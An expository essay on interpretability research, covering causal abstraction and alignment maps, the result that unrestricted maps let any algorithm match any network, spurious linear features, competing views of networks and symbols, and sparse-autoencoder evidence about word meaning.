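Each input is 0 or 1, each max in the first two lines is one neuron, and y = 0 means "yes".

| Input | a | b | y | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pairs match | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| Only the second pair matches | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | no |
| Only the first pair matches | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | no |
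| Neither pair matches | 1 | 1 | 0 | yes |

Suppose that only the first pair matches, so the answer is "no". If we replace the values of the two neurons used to compute *a* with their values from a run in which the first pair differs, *a* becomes 1 and the answer becomes "yes". Changing "same" to "different" for the first pair in the algorithm also changes its answer to "yes". For every such swap, the network and the algorithm give the same answer, so the network implements the algorithm. The full network also has neurons that help compute *y* but correspond to nothing in the algorithm. A description can therefore ignore much of a network's internal detail and still predict the result of every intervention it covers.

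Here each variable in the algorithm has its own neurons. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement under interventions alone doesn't reveal where a network represents each variable. Constructive abstraction, a stricter version of the standard, therefore requires separate parts of the network for separate variables. Trained networks rarely have this separation. According to Geiger and colleagues, researchers who trained a network on the same puzzle could not match sets of neurons to the algorithm's variables, but found a match after rotating the coordinates of a hidden layer. So in practice, researchers apply an invertible function, called an alignment map, to the activations and look for the variables in the new coordinates. Alignment search is one way to learn such a map.

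### Matching any algorithm to any network

A match proves less when the map has more freedom. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a second circuit for the puzzle. One of its variables records whether the first pair matches, and another records the final answer. No variable records whether the second pair matches, but this follows from the other two. A map that computes this value from them makes the circuit match the original algorithm, even though the circuit itself never computed it.

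Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a much more general result. With no limit on the alignment map, any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves the task, under four further conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
- Some activation in each layer leads to each possible output.
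- The network has enough layers and neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.

Roughly, the activations then contain enough information to identify the whole input, so the map can carry out the algorithm itself. It can calculate the variables from the input and, after a swap, choose an activation that produces the required answer. Sutter and colleagues describe this as a form of extreme overfitting.

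Their experiments found such maps in practice. The task was to complete sentences such as "Ann and Bob found a coin. Bob gave it to", where the answer is "Ann". The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records which name is repeated. With a flexible map, Pythia models with random weights matched this algorithm on 100 per cent of swaps, although they couldn't do the task. A model with 410 million parameters began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but the most flexible map fitted it almost perfectly throughout training. A linear map approached a perfect fit only in the fully trained model, and its accuracy roughly followed the model's accuracy on the task.

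The philosophers Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 had already argued that simple definitions of implementation are trivial, because a loose enough mapping lets a physical system count as running almost any program. Later definitions required the system's causal structure to match the program's. The new theorem shows that this requirement doesn't solve the problem unless something also limits the mapping.

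### Restricting the map or demanding generalisation

One reply is to allow only linear maps. This is partly justified because later parts of a network can easily read linearly available information. But some small recurrent networks store sequences in a non-linear form, which a linear map would miss. Sutter and colleagues call the choice a dilemma. Restricting the map may hide real structure, and there is no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow.

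Linear maps can also create false structure. Suppose a model has two relevant numbers at the subject of a sentence. The first encodes the subject's gender, and the second determines whether the verb will be singular (negative) or plural (positive). "The man next to the counter" gives (−3, −1) and "The woman next to the counter" gives (3, −1), so both take "is". An experimenter then replaces the first sentence's component along the diagonal direction (0.71, 0.71) with the second sentence's. The two components differ by 4.24, so the replacement adds (3, 3) to the first sentence's values, giving (0, 2), and the verb becomes "are". This makes gender appear to control whether the verb is singular or plural, even though the model never uses gender to choose the verb.

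Sutter, Yao and colleagues (*Parasite Features*, 2026) proved that an invertible linear map can link two such directions whenever the groups of inputs are far enough apart, and that a rotation can do so under stricter conditions. They then produced a false link between gender and verb number in a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters. A rotation alone had some effect, but the link became strong, even on sentences held out from training, when the map could also transform two of the rotated dimensions.

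This description is easy to reject because the model's ordinary sentences contradict it. The same error is harder to spot when the proposed algorithm gives correct answers. For example, a model adding 27 and 64 might store the carried 1 as a variable, in which case removing the carry should change the answer from 91 to 81. In Llama 3.1 8B, searching with rotations did not find such a variable, but searching with the slightly more flexible map did. Deleting the two dimensions it found lowered the model's accuracy at addition only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, compared with an average of 99.12 after deleting random pairs. The model therefore seems to have little need of this "carry" to add, but the test isn't conclusive because other components could have compensated for the deletion.

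As a second, geometric check, Sutter and colleagues moved activations within the two dimensions and recorded how the output changed. For genuine subject–verb agreement, singular and plural sentences already lay in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs. For the two false features, the direction that separated the inputs was perpendicular to the one that changed the output.

Geiger and colleagues give a different reply to the triviality theorem. They are inclined to accept that a network implements any algorithm that some map can match to it, because the map gives control over the network's behaviour. But they deny that every such match explains the behaviour, because an explanation should also predict what happens in new cases. If a child solves the puzzle with shapes and faces by comparing two relations, the child should also solve it with arrows. If the child fails, the algorithm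 was too general a description of what the child had learned.

This requirement rules out many of the maps that overfit. The flexible maps of the 2025 experiments failed when the test sentences contained names absent from training. But the map that linked gender to verb number worked on new sentences, so ordinary held-out examples are not a sufficient test. A better test is to use the description to predict when the unaltered model will succeed or fail. Geiger and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Huang and others, in which variables found with linear maps helped predict a model's behaviour on unfamiliar versions of a task, such as comparing prices in a different currency.

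### Three views of what remains unexplained

A description that passes these tests may still fail in some cases, as the role-filler formula does for GPT-OSS. McCoy and colleagues contrast three views of how networks relate to symbols, and each leads to different expectations about the failures.

Eliminativists hold that theories of neural computation can replace symbolic ones, and that symbols are a loose summary, "occasionally useful but often misleading", as a 2010 phrase quoted by McCoy and colleagues puts it. The best evidence for eliminativism is that exceptions to symbolic rules often follow a pattern. Pythia has separate plural features for people and objects, models retrieve facts less precisely from the middle of a list, and the network that Goodale and Mascarenhas retested did much better when the held-out colour was green than when it was yellow. A symbolic rule doesn't explain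 any of these differences. If eliminativism is right, more of the unexplained behaviour will turn out to depend on frequency, similarity and context, until a complete list of exceptions amounts to a description of the network itself. But eliminativists have to explain why edits designed from symbolic structure alone usually work.

Implementationalists, including Fodor and Pylyshyn, hold that a network can behave like a symbol system only by implementing one. Their best evidence comes from cases where the symbolic description is almost perfect, such as the small networks that manipulate lists of letters. If a network treats any token in a given role alike, something in it has to act as a variable. If they are right, the description's remaining failures come from flaws in the analysis, such as badly chosen roles or too little data for fitting the formula, or from cases where the network itself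 doesn't behave systematically. Better analysis of the same network should therefore remove most of the failures on tasks the network performs reliably.

Limitivism, the view of Smolensky and of McCoy and colleagues, holds that networks come closer to symbol systems as some quantity approaches a limit, but never reach them in practice. Its best evidence is that the formula usually works but is not exact, and that a decoder read the formula's vectors more accurately than the model's own. Limitivism predicts that the part the formula doesn't explain will shrink as the quantity approaches its limit, but won't disappear.

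This prediction is hard to test because McCoy and colleagues leave open whether the relevant quantity is the amount of training, the size of the network, numerical precision, the sharpness of choices like the softmax's, or the absence of noise. Until someone settles on one of these, almost any failure rate is compatible with limitivism. One could make the same edits in increasingly large models, or at successive stages of training, and see whether the failure rate falls steadily. If better roles removed the failures without any change to the model, that would favour implementationalism instead.

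McCoy and colleagues suggest that the deviations from symbolic structure may also be useful, because they could let a network combine rule-like processing with the fuzzier, statistical side of language. A more flexible version of their formula allows a role to hold a weighted mixture of fillers, such as mostly "dog" and partly "cat". If this version fitted language models better, some of what now looks like error would be counted as structure.

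A network can also have symbolic structure that is real but approximate. In *Not-So-Strange Love*, McCoy (2026) recalls an experiment in which he and others trained a network on many invented languages, all drawn from a symbolic theory of syllable structure. The network could then learn the syllable patterns of a new language from 100 examples, whereas standard networks needed 20,000. It could also learn languages that the theory rules out, but only from far more data. The training had put the theory's structure into the network, but the theory's strict boundary between possible and impossible languages had become a difference in how hard they were to learn. McCoy suggests that the same system can be discrete at an abstract level of description and graded at the level of the network.

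### Grammar and word meaning

How symbolic a network is may also depend on what it is processing. In *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and continuous approaches to language*, Boleda (2025) argues that language models encode grammar in a near-discrete way and word meanings more diffusely. By "near-discrete" she means that a small part of the network plays a causal and interpretable role in handling one piece of linguistic information. Functions such as the sigmoid make both kinds of encoding possible, since their output varies gradually for inputs near zero and is almost all-or-nothing for inputs far from zero.

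One of Boleda's examples is a pre-transformer translation model in which changing a single neuron turned the French for "supported" from the past tense (*a appuyé*) to the present (*appuie*). She also cites an inspection of the attention heads in the smallest GPT-2, which found that about 90 per cent had several unrelated functions. The other 10 per cent matter to her argument because a network could work without such specialised parts. She admits that her definition is fuzzy, and that networks have backup components, so a part with a clear function is often not the only one that performs it.

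Her view predicts that symbolic descriptions will leave little unexplained in grammar and much more in word meaning. But some grammatical rules aren't strict. English allows both "A group of students is" and "A group of students are", because the meaning of "group" affects agreement.

Boleda has since become more doubtful. In a talk in January 2026, *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and distributed approaches to language*, she described a near-symbolic mechanism that has nothing to do with grammar. In many models, a few dimensions of the last layer have extreme values for most inputs and favour frequent words such as "the". Pythia 12B has 36 such dimensions. The other dimensions have to counteract them when a rarer word is correct. She worried that starting with a textbook category and looking for it in a model is a bit like cherry-picking, and can miss mechanisms of this kind. Unfinished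 work on how much of a network each prediction requires had also found little evidence of widespread near-symbolic processing. Its early results suggested that grammar may not need less of the network than word meaning does.

A further question is whether word meanings have parts. Holists think a word gets its meaning from its relations to many other words. Language models seem to fit this view, since they give similar vectors to words with similar meanings. Sparse autoencoders suggest a different picture, in which "king" might be a sum of features such as "royal" and "masculine". Grindrod (2026) argues in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* that rebuilding a vector from features doesn't prove that the features are parts of a meaning. If someone printed every English word on its own sheet of paper and cut each sheet into ten strips, many strips would be interchangeable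 and the words could be rebuilt from them, but no strip would be part of a word's meaning.

The features also make poor building blocks. For "growing" in a sentence from *Moby-Dick*, Grindrod found four main features in a small model. One responded to forms of "grow", which leaves little of the word's core meaning for the others to supply. The others responded to the ending "-ing", to words that predict "me" or "myself", and to verbs connected with the body. In a random sample from Gemma 2 2B, features responded to things as specific as salt, air conditioning and a keyword in program code. Grindrod concludes that the holistic picture still holds, provided that the features are countable.

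If holism is right, larger dictionaries should keep revealing finer distinctions instead of settling on a basic stock of meanings. Researchers choose the size of a dictionary, so the growth from about 4,000 features to 34 million, far more than there are words in English, does not by itself show that holism is right. But no basic stock has emerged, and even two autoencoders of the same size, trained on the same activations, share only some of their features.
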